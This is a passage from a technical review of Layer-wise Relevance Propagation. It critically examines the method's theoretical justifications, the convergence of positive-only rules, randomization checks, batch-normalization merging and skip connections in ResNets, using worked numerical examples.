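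In the original running example, by contrast, the z+ rule has valid root points at (1, 1) and (0, 0), both on the edge of the correct region, and the assumption of a constant factor holds exactly. But its scores of (3, 1) match none of the three definitions. Valid root points are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for scores to equal contributions.

The four propositions and the root-point experiment refute the claim that the Taylor derivation guarantees the scores, but they don't show how far the scores are from any definition of a contribution. Sixt and Landgraf's separate test on visual questions is evidence against the scores themselves, because the z+ heatmaps hardly changed when the answer being explained changed.

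Users of LRP can respond that they never needed the guarantee. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe composites as a practice that emerged tacitly and support it mainly with empirical results. On visual inspection, composite heatmaps seemed less affected by noisy gradients than single-rule heatmaps and differed more between classes. The 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues likewise advises users to inspect their network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand.

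This is a reasonable way to develop a heuristic, but scores can have little noise, differ between classes and be easy to understand without being equal to the contributions.

The rule with the clearest Taylor derivation also doesn't reliably perform best. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compared rules on synthetic graphs, and the z+ rule was among the weaker ones. The paper used the epsilon rule for the rest of its analyses because of this comparison, without appealing to root points.

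Another response is to repair the derivation. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that root points can fall outside the region where the network is linear and proposes to optimize their selection. A better search could satisfy the first proposition, but the third would remain a problem, because many valid root points can give different scores and the search objective would determine which one is chosen. The scores would approximate contributions only if that objective included a definition of contribution.

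Some of LRP's developers still cite the original justification. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes LRP as mathematically justified by first-order deep Taylor decomposition. Its co-authors include Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller, who both worked on the 2015 proposal. This justification covers at most individual neurons, under the assumption of a constant factor. Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory for deep networks and recommended methods with a more direct motivation, such as finding which information one can delete without changing the output.

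### Relevance as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the gradient and the alpha-beta rule from two-player games instead of Taylor expansions. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game played backward through the network.

In the first game, a token starts at the output neuron. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops, for a payoff of zero, or continues. Continuing moves the token to a random neuron one layer down, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights, and multiplies later payoffs by their sum. A negative weight also passes the turn to the opponent. A bias is an immediate payoff, and the final payoff is the value of the input the token reaches. A player does best to stop whenever continuing is worth less than zero, so the value of each turn is the larger of zero and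 the value of continuing, which is what a ReLU computes.

The first theorem states that the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the total weight of the token's arrivals there on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of its arrivals on the opponent's turn. In the running example, x₁ receives a weight of 1 through h₁ and another 1 through h₂, both on the first player's turn. x₂ receives 1 through h₁ on the opponent's turn and 1 through h₂ on the first player's turn. The differences are 2 and 0, which are the derivatives of y with respect to x₁ and x₂ at (2, 1).

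In the second game, the players choose the next neuron themselves and receive a bonus for spreading their choices. The bonus is the entropy of their choice probabilities multiplied by a constant, the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the players do best by choosing each neuron with probability proportional to its activation times the absolute weight, separately for positive and negative weights. By the second theorem, the resulting arrivals reproduce the alpha-beta rule in ReLU networks when the positive and negative paths are weighted by α and β.

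Under the z+ rule, the token moves from the output to h₁ with probability ¼ and to h₂ with probability ¾. From h₁ it always moves to x₁, and from h₂ it moves to x₁ with probability ⅔. It therefore reaches x₁ with probability ¾ and x₂ with probability ¼. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 4 gives the rule's relevance scores, (3, 1).

Deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the z+ case and left the general alpha-beta rule as an open problem, which the second theorem solves. The theorem holds for every α and β, including α = 2, β = 1, which failed to conserve relevance in the running example, so it does not identify which settings are good. It also holds for the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), in which the z+ rule gives a third of the output to an input that has no effect.

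The temperature is also a choice, since the value of 1 that reproduces LRP doesn't follow from any definition of contribution. Halving the temperature in the paper's implementation squares the terms that determine the probabilities, so the token moves from the output to h₁ with probability 0.1 and from h₂ to x₁ with probability 0.8. The scores become (3.28, 0.72).

*Playing the Network Backward* distinguishes its backward game from the game behind Shapley values, which explain the contributions of inputs relative to a baseline. The backward game explains how relevance moves through the network, so it describes the alpha-beta rule exactly but doesn't connect the rule to contributions.

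It does suggest new variants of the rules. One adaptation of the alpha-beta rule located objects better than every other method the paper compared on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. This shows that relevance fell where expected, which is weaker evidence than agreement with measured contributions.

### Relevance for sets of neurons

Xiong and colleagues assign relevance to walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron from each layer. A walk's relevance is the share of the output that passes along it. They require three properties: the empty set of walks has zero relevance, the set of all walks has a relevance of 1, and the relevance of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their relevances. These are the rules of probability, except that relevance can be negative.

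The relevance of a neuron is then the sum over all walks through it, just as a marginal probability is a sum of joint probabilities. Conditional relevance is also a ratio, as in probability theory. For LRP-0, the running example has the following walks:

| Walk to the output | Relevance at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| x₁ through h₁ | 0.5 |
| x₂ through h₁ | −0.25 |
| x₁ through h₂ | 0.5 |
| x₂ through h₂ | 0.25 |

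The total for x₂ is zero, but its relevance given h₁ is −0.25/0.25 = −1, and its relevance given h₂ is 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. Unlike the heatmap, these values show that x₂ suppresses one hidden neuron and excites the other. Xiong and colleagues use the same calculations on VGG-16 to find groups of neurons in different layers that respond together to features of a class.

The three properties don't determine the relevance of the individual walks. The z+ rule assigns the four walks relevances of 0.25, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, which also add up to 1. Xiong and colleagues present the framework as general enough to include any propagation method that conserves relevance. It therefore has the same weakness as conservation. The relevance of each walk still has to come from an LRP rule, and that rule needs a separate justification.

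They also report quantitative tests on VGG-16, which they consider strong evidence that their approach is faithful. Only the tests could provide such evidence, because the relevances satisfy the three properties whether or not they match contributions. In the running example, h₁ has a relevance of ¼, and setting it to zero lowers the output by a quarter, from 4 to 3. With the threshold of 3 at the output, the z+ rule still gives h₁ a relevance of ¼, but setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

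## Why positive-only rules can ignore the later layers

Deep Taylor decomposition originally prescribed the z+ rule for every layer except the first. This rule passes relevance through positive terms only. In a deep network, it can produce nearly the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog", because the last layers, which distinguish the two, hardly affect the heatmap. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to the way the rule combines layers.

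### Relevance as a product of matrices

For a given input, the forward run determines what share of each neuron's relevance the z+ rule passes to each neuron below. We can write the shares for one layer as a matrix Z, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower neuron. If r lists the relevances in the upper layer, Zr lists those in the lower layer. Over n layers, the scores of the inputs are

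R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · r

where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input, and r now lists the relevances at the output.

In the running example at (2, 1), the hidden layer's columns are (1, 0) for h₁ and (⅔, ⅓) for h₂. These equal the token's probabilities in the backward game.

These matrices have no negative entries and each column adds up to 1, so each layer averages its columns. Repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B starts with all its relevance on the second.

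| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Two patterns with the same total differ by (d, −d), which the matrix turns into (0.3d, −0.3d). After n layers, the difference is 0.3ⁿ times its original size. Both patterns approach (4/7, 3/7), which depends on the matrix but not on the class.

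Negative shares can prevent this. In the running example, the hidden layer reduces such a difference to a third under the z+ rule and to two thirds under the gamma rule with γ = 1, but LRP-0 enlarges it by a third. If five layers had these same shares, a difference of 1 would shrink to 0.004 under the z+ rule and to 0.13 under the gamma rule with γ = 1, but grow to 4.2 under LRP-0.

### The rank-one theorem

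A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c, so the relevance at the top can change the scale and sign of the result but not its pattern. People usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the differences in scale.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices have bounded size and converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two corresponding upper neurons pass relevance to entirely different lower neurons.

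The proof is based on the angles between the columns of the matrix product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a positive combination of the old columns. The new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span, so the largest angle between them can't grow, and under the stated conditions it shrinks to zero.

For the z+ rule, we can also calculate how fast the patterns must converge. The overlap between two upper neurons is the sum, over all lower neurons, of the smaller of the two shares they pass down. For the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. We measure the difference between two patterns as the fraction of relevance that would have to move to turn one into the other. If v is the smallest overlap between any two neurons in a layer, the layer reduces this difference to at most 1 − v of its previous size, which is 0.3 in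 this example. When two neurons have no overlap, the bound is 1 and the layer need not bring their patterns any closer.

The theorem covers the limit of infinitely many layers, not a network with sixteen, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as covering a single position. With non-negative matrices, the columns of the product converged exponentially fast, even when half the entries in the matrices were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

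Depth isn't always necessary, because the z+ rule also discards the negative weights that may distinguish one class from another. The earlier network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), which equals x₁ for non-negative inputs, shows this if we add a third hidden neuron and a second class that equals x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

y_A = h₁ − h₂, y_B = h₁ − h₃

The two classes depend on entirely different inputs. At (2, 1), LRP-0 gives (2, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. These scores are correct under all three definitions of a contribution with a zero baseline. The z+ rule sends all the relevance of either class through h₁. It gives class B scores of (0.67, 0.33), half of the (1.33, 0.67) it gives class A, so the two heatmaps are identical after rescaling.

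### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. They also tested a small network of four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

One example used the z+ rule (α = 1, β = 0) to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph. With both heatmaps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, a measure of its total size, was 0.000371. A second test compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class on all the images, using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures. The similarity was very close to 1 for rules that converge and between about 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

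To find where the information disappears, one experiment replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers, propagated it downward, and repeated this with different random numbers. At each lower layer, it measured the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths.

| Rule or method | Behaviour of random relevance on the way down |
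|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (z+) | Converges among the fastest; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Converges to a similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16; noisier heatmaps |
| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position of the image. A value near 1 means that the mixture of features at each position no longer depends on the relevance from later layers, but the total relevance at that position still might. Comparing whole heatmaps between classes therefore gives better evidence that the overall pattern is fixed.

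The setting α = 2, β = 1 converged in the measurements, although the theorem doesn't cover it because it produces negative shares. This is probably because fixing α and β limits how much any neuron can amplify its relevance, whereas LRP-0 has no such limit. The absolute values of a neuron's shares add up to at most 3, and the shares are spread over many lower neurons, so differences between upper neurons still tend to average out.

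DeepLIFT also divides contributions into positive and negative parts, but the two parts interact. When negative relevance passes through a negative weight, it becomes positive relevance for the neuron below. Sixt and colleagues tested a modified version without this interaction, which left two separate chains of matrices. It converged, as their theory predicts. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the comparison between methods, because they changed only the feature they believed to be responsible.

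They suggest that few people had noticed the problem partly because photographs in the usual datasets tend to contain one labelled object, so a heatmap that outlines the object looks right for the class people ask about. They also suggest that when a heatmap looks wrong, people can easily blame the network. Some developers had nevertheless seen the symptom. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) reports that Montavon, Samek and Müller had advised using few fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

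### Convolutions and composites

Convolutions slow the convergence because each neuron receives input from only a small patch. If the patch is a single position, neurons at different positions share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. The features at each position still converge, but relevance never moves between positions.

With 3 × 3 patches, relevance can spread by one position per layer in each direction. On a 7 × 7 map, relevance from two opposite corners can reach a common neuron after three layers. On a 224 × 224 map without pooling, it would take 112 layers. The late layers of ResNet-50 operate on 7 × 7 maps, where Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image.

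A composite can fix part of this problem. In VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers lets the class influence how much relevance reaches each position of the last convolutional map. This fits Kohlbrenner and colleagues' observation that composite heatmaps differ more between classes.

Below that map, the composite switches to an alpha-beta rule and the same problem recurs. In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the last convolutional map has 8 × 8 positions, so changing the class can brighten or dim each of 64 coarse regions but can't bring out different details within a region. In Sixt and colleagues' VGG-16 tests, composite heatmaps also changed mainly by local scaling. A composite can therefore separate a cat from a dog when they are in different parts of a photograph, but it is less suited to showing which details of one animal support "Persian cat" over another breed.

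The composite didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages each feature over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so LRP-0 at the top can do little to direct relevance to particular places. The alpha-beta rule in the late convolutional layers then mixes the relevance across the image.

Some methods instead subtract the heatmaps of competing classes. Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018, computes one z+ heatmap for the chosen class and another for all other classes, rescales both, and keeps the positive part of the difference. Subtraction removes the pattern the heatmaps share but does not recover the class information lost as they converge. In the two-neuron example, the difference between any two classes' heatmaps is always a multiple of (1, −1), so only its size and sign can depend on the class.

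### A different answer and a different question

The good results of α = 1, β = 0 on CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of questions about geometric shapes, seemed to contradict these findings. Arras, Osman and Samek, who published the benchmark in a journal in 2022, suggested that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". They also compared them with heatmaps for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

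Changing the question clearly moved relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference to the heatmap. The average difference between heatmaps was small in both comparisons because most of the image stayed the same. However, changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with the largest possible difference as changing the answer did.

The network's convolutional layers turn the image into an 8 × 8 map of features. The network then forms all 4,096 ordered pairs of positions and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. A different question therefore changes the activations in the layers that process the pairs, which changes the shares the z+ rule uses to distribute relevance. But explaining a different answer to the same question changes only the relevance at the output, and the rule mostly averages out that change.

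Sixt and Landgraf call the effect of the question an information leak, which seems too harsh because the question is a real input that the network needs to find the right object. The heatmaps reflect the match between the question and regions of the image, which is part of the computation, but they don't explain why the network answered "cube" instead of "sphere".

The benchmark result and the objection are therefore compatible. Arras and colleagues tested whether relevance falls on the object the question is about, and the z+ rule can pass that test without using the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that, as a result, the heatmap would not reveal the change if someone retrained only the final layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube".

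### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more general check. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap stays the same when the network computes something else, it can't be explaining what the trained network computed. The main method they reported as failing was guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

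Sixt and colleagues applied the check to LRP, randomizing VGG-16 from the last layer towards the first. Heatmaps from the converging rules stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers had random weights. Sometimes the whole heatmap changed sign, as expected if the random last layer makes the explained score negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared both the new heatmap and its inverse with the heatmap from before randomization, and reported the higher similarity.

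A 2023 paper by Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom develop LRP, disputes what such results mean. According to Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, the 2023 paper argues that randomizing from the top down is likely to preserve the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations still make large contributions. Activations below the randomized layers don't change. The 2023 paper also reports that methods rank differently on this check than on tests that remove parts of the input.

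A linear model shows why the objection has some force. Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is evaluated at (10, 1), with both weights drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The correct scores are 10w₁ and w₂, and the score of x₁ has the larger absolute value in about 94% of draws. A perfectly faithful method would therefore highlight x₁ both before and after randomization in most cases. Some similarity between the two heatmaps is legitimate, and a method with higher similarity isn't necessarily worse.

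The objection is a weaker defense of the heatmaps for different classes. Comparing "cat" with "dog" doesn't change the weights or activations, so no artificial network is involved. Large activations could still matter for both classes, but in the three-neuron network above, the z+ rule produces identical patterns for two classes that depend on different inputs.

### Bounds on the size of the scores

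Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer another explanation for the low sensitivity to randomization. They calculate how far relevance can range under the alpha-beta rule, where α = 1 + β. For an output of 1 and n layers, the distance between the highest and lowest possible score is at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0, and 1 if β = 0

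The bound doesn't contain the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. A similar bound can be derived for the gamma rule if gamma is large enough to limit the negative terms at every neuron, so the weights still matter indirectly.

With β = 1 and ten layers, the formula gives 786,432. A tighter limit is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, because this setting can at most triple the total absolute relevance in each layer. But a limit on the size of the scores doesn't explain why their pattern stays the same. At β = 0, for example, the bound allows any non-negative heatmap whose scores add up to at most 1, including heatmaps that have nothing in common. The bound helps explain why randomization doesn't change the scale of the scores much, while the rank-one theorem concerns their pattern.

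The bounds are more informative about averaging. Some users average the heatmaps of many altered copies of an image, such as recoloured ones. Binder and colleagues measured how much two such averages differ on 1,000 ImageNet images. For 50 recoloured copies on ResNet-50, the difference was about 1,500 times larger for the squared gradient than for the z+ rule. Most of that gap came from differences in the heatmaps' scale, and normalizing them reduced the ratio to 2.6.

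With the z+ rule, a stable mean therefore takes fewer copies. But a stable mean is not evidence of faithfulness, and Binder and colleagues say they don't aim to establish which method is superior. The advantage also depends on the rule and the network. On an image transformer, the normalized means for the gamma rule varied more than those for the gradient.

### Heatmaps as pictures of the input

Zheng and colleagues propose that these heatmaps show which information from the input the network used, and that readers shouldn't treat them as scores. Their theory covers guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, which both remove terms from the backward pass that would point away from the activations.

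In a layer with many neurons whose random weights favour no direction, the ReLU leaves active only the neurons whose weight vectors point to the same side as the input. When these vectors are added, their components perpendicular to the input cancel, so the sum points along the input. The ordinary gradient adds some of the vectors with negative coefficients, which disrupts this alignment. If a rule removes the negative coefficients, the result approximates the input. A second theorem supports extending this to several layers. It shows that if the weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, relevance aligned with one layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below than random relevance does.

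On this account, the heatmap stays recognizable after the weights are randomized because random weights reproduce the input especially well. Zheng and colleagues confirmed on VGG-16 that heatmaps resemble the image more closely with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's heatmap kept the outline of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. They take this as a sign that the later layers had filtered out the background. Trained weights satisfy the theory's conditions less well than random ones, so the theory is less precise for the networks people want to explain.

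The theory also simplifies the z+ rule. Each neuron has its own denominator in the rule, but Zheng and colleagues treat the denominators as a common scale that rescaling the heatmap removes. In the running example, the z+ rule gives scores in the ratio 3 to 1, while positive weights without the denominators give 4 to 1.

Zheng and colleagues present two experiments as evidence against competing explanations. In the first, they removed most of the connections in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of a fully connected layer's input neurons. The heatmaps changed much more than under randomization, which they take as evidence against the rank-one account. The result refutes the claim that no change to the upper layers can affect the heatmaps. But removing so many neurons can confine relevance to a few positions, and convolutions spread it only slowly, so the result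 may be compatible with the theorem.

The other experiment addresses the argument about large activations. Zheng and colleagues propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% that were not zero. Starting from low layers, the two choices gave different results. Starting from high layers, both gave nearly the original heatmap, so the heatmap can stay nearly the same without the large activations. However, the rank-one theorem also predicts this result, because it implies that the starting relevance matters less as it passes through more layers.

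To further support their reading, they fed heatmaps from guided backpropagation back into a network trained on CIFAR-10. The decision stayed much the same for some images and changed substantially for others, and the network's original predictions were more often correct in the first group. This suggests that the heatmaps retain usable information about the image, as anything resembling the image would, but it doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to the output.

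If the alignment theory is right, a z+ heatmap can still show which parts of an image survive the network's filtering, but the usual reading of relevance as a share of the output would be wrong. Even a random network produces a recognizable picture with scores that add up to the output.

### What a randomization check can detect

A failed check is most informative when we also know how the contributions should have changed. In the three-neuron network, suppose we replace the output weights of class A with those of class B. At (2, 1), the leave-one-out scores change from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and the LRP-0 scores change in exactly the same way. The z+ rule halves both scores, so their ratio stays the same. This is definitely an error here, but in a large network we would first have to calculate some contributions to know how much change to expect.

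Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because it requires only that the heatmap change. Random noise that depended on the weights would pass. LRP-0 is sensitive to the later layers but still misses the joint contribution of inputs in a saturated network. The composite heatmaps for VGG-16 also change under randomization, although the later convolutional layers have little influence on their details.

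## Batch normalization, skip connections and equivalent networks

A randomization check changes the function a network computes and tests whether the heatmap changes. One can also keep the function and change how the network computes it. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give equivalent networks the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance.

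Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and integrated gradients all meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. So if an LRP rule gives an input scores that differ by d in two equivalent networks, at least one score is wrong by d/2 or more under any of these definitions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that scores that don't meet the requirement may carry information about the architecture. That information could help someone study how a network works inside, but it introduces error when people read the score as an input's contribution to the output.

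### A counterexample that depends on the biases

Sundararajan and colleagues based their case against LRP on two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. Both output 0 when x₁ is below 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) otherwise. At (3, 1), both output 1.

In f, the output neuron receives 3, −1 and a bias of −1. If LRP-0 leaves the bias out, the denominator is 2 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In g, the output neuron receives 2 and −1, so the same procedure gives (2, −1).

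When the denominators include the biases, f and g get the same scores. The total in f is 1, so the scores are (3, −1). In g, the first hidden neuron receives a relevance of 2. Its total is also 2, with 3 from x₁ and −1 from the bias, so it passes 3/2 of its relevance to x₁, and the scores are again (3, −1).

| Score at (3, 1), baseline (0, 0) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, biases left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
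| LRP-0, biases included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gamma, γ = 1, biases included | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Shapley value and integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

This holds for ReLU networks in general. When the denominators include the biases, LRP-0 equals gradient × input, and equivalent networks have the same gradient, at least where no neuron's total is exactly zero. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 therefore violates implementation invariance only in versions that drop the biases, although You et al. cite the counterexample as showing that LRP in general violates it.

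Invariant scores can still be wrong. At (3, 1), the scores (3, −1) match none of the three definitions. Leaving out the biases happens to give the Shapley values in f, but not in g.

The gamma and z+ rules can violate invariance even in networks without biases. For non-negative inputs, the earlier network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) is equivalent to ReLU(x₁). At (2, 1), the z+ rule assigns x₂ a third of the output in the first network but correctly assigns it nothing in the second.

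### Batch normalization

Most convolutional networks since the mid-2010s contain pairs of layers that one can rewrite in this way. Batch normalization rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread, which makes training faster and more stable. During training, it computes the mean and spread from the current batch of examples. Afterwards it uses stored values, so it turns a neuron's total z into

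z′ = g · (z − μ)/s + d

where μ is the stored mean, s is the stored standard deviation, and g and d are a scale and a shift that the network has learned. All four are constants in a trained network. We can therefore merge the normalization with the linear layer before it by using the weights and bias

w′ = (g/s) · w, b′ = d + (g/s) · (b − μ)

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) derives these formulas. It also derives similar ones for when the normalization comes after the ReLU and merges with the next linear layer instead. Such merging is a common form of canonization, which means rewriting a network into an equivalent standard form before applying LRP.

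Suppose that two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, so that z is 2, and that the normalization computes 2 · (z − 1), which also equals 2. In the merged layer, the inputs contribute 6 and −2 and the bias contributes −2. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their total, 2, so the inputs receive 3 and −1 times the output's relevance. In the separate layers, the normalization's output is the sum of 4 from z and a shift of −2, so z receives 4/2 = 2 times the relevance. The linear layer then multiplies this by 3/2 and −1/2, which again gives 3 and −1.

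With γ = 1, the positive terms double. The merged layer then has terms of 12, −2 and −2, which add up to 8, so it passes on 12/8 = 1.5 and −2/8 = −0.25. In the separate layers, the normalization passes on 8/6, and the linear layer splits this into shares of 6/5 and −1/5.

| Relevance passed on, per unit received | LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged layers | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.25) |
| Separate layers | (3, −1) | (1.6, −0.27) |
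| Normalization skipped | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.2, −0.2) |

If z′ is the output, its relevance is 2, and the inputs' contributions are 6 and −2 under all three definitions with a zero baseline. LRP-0 gives these scores with or without merging. The gamma rule gives the first input 3 in the merged network and 3.2 in the unmerged one, so merging determines which score a user gets but doesn't bring it closer to 6.

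In the last row, the implementation passes relevance through the normalization unchanged, as some early work on LRP did, and the LRP-0 scores are half their correct size. This factor varies from neuron to neuron, so rescaling the finished heatmap cannot correct the error. At z = 1.1, for example, the normalization should multiply the relevance it receives by 11.

Skipping the normalization can also reverse the signs of the contributions, because training does not keep the scale g positive. If the normalization computes −2 · (z − 3), the output at z = 2 is again 2, but the first input now lowers it by 6 and the second raises it by 2. An implementation that skips the normalization and applies the z+ rule gives all the relevance to the first input, even though that input lowers the output.

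Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with skipping on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, where their network had seven convolutional layers and about 94% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, merging gave heatmaps with a clearer contrast between object and background, especially when the background was cluttered. On MNIST, the results of the two treatments differed little for the convolutional network. In fully connected networks with batch normalization, both treatments marked the whole centre of the image, and Guillemot and colleagues advise caution with such networks.

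They judged the heatmaps by eye and expected a good one to mark what a person would mark, so the comparison is evidence about plausibility, not faithfulness. You and colleagues cite this paper and a 2021 paper by Yeom and colleagues for the claim that LRP is not implementation invariant with batch normalization. The worked example supports that claim for the gamma rule but not for LRP-0.

A better argument for merging applies when the normalization follows a ReLU. If the normalization is left separate, it can pass negative values to the next convolution, which violates the gamma rule's assumption of non-negative inputs. After merging, the convolution receives the ReLU's non-negative output directly. However, many convolutions pad the image with zeros. If the network adds these zeros after the normalization, a merged layer with a single bias gives slightly different results at the border.

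Merging a normalization layer into a neighboring linear layer also requires the normalization to use constants. An older type of layer divides activations by a quantity computed from the same image, so it can't be merged this way and needs a separate extension of LRP. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) provides one. Layer normalization in transformers raises a similar problem.

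### Where two branches meet

A skip connection carries a layer's activations past one or more layers and adds them to the output of those layers. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with skip connections. In each block, one branch applies three convolutions to the block's input, and the other carries the input forward either unchanged or through a single linear layer.

LRP-0 treats the addition in a skip connection as a neuron with a weight of 1 for each branch. If the branches carry 3 and −2, their sum is 1, and they receive 3 and −2 times its relevance. This is correct for the addition itself, since removing the first branch would lower the sum by 3 and removing the second would raise it by 2. But the total absolute relevance grows fivefold, and this growth can compound across blocks. Even if the branches carry 1.1 and −0.1 in every block, the total can grow by a factor of up to 1.2 per block, or about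 18 over 16 blocks.

The most direct way to limit this is to ignore the signs. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), Otsuki, Iida and colleagues proposed dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the branches, so branches with values 3 and −2 receive shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The shares are non-negative and add up to one, so the addition conserves relevance and cannot amplify it.

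However, Bach and colleagues used this same division as an example of scores that conserve relevance without being meaningful, because it credits a term that lowers the total. The error matters less if both branches lead back to the same inputs in the same proportions, because the shares then recombine. The branches usually don't do this in a convolutional network, because an unchanged skip connection leads to one position while the other branch spreads relevance over the surrounding positions.

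A programmer can also write a block with a skip connection in two equivalent ways. Suppose the branch that outputs −2 ends in a linear layer whose terms are 4 and −6. The programmer can compute −2 first and then add 3, or treat 3, 4 and −6 as the terms of a single neuron.

| Relevance passed on, per unit received | Skip connection (3) | Term of 4 | Term of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, written either way | 3 | 4 | −6 |
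| z+, one neuron with three terms | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| z+, separate addition | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute-value split, then z+ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The z+ rule can therefore send either all of the relevance or less than half of it along the skip connection in networks that compute the same function.

### Results on ResNet-50

Otsuki and colleagues used the z+ rule in the linear layers, passed relevance through batch normalization unchanged, and rounded the finished heatmap to a few levels, a step they call Heat Quantization. They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are added from most to least relevant, and the deletion score is the corresponding area as pixels are removed in the same order. The combined score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

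| Method, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier LRP | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.062 | −0.011 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the new method also scored highest, at 0.582, followed by Score-CAM, a related method, at 0.457.

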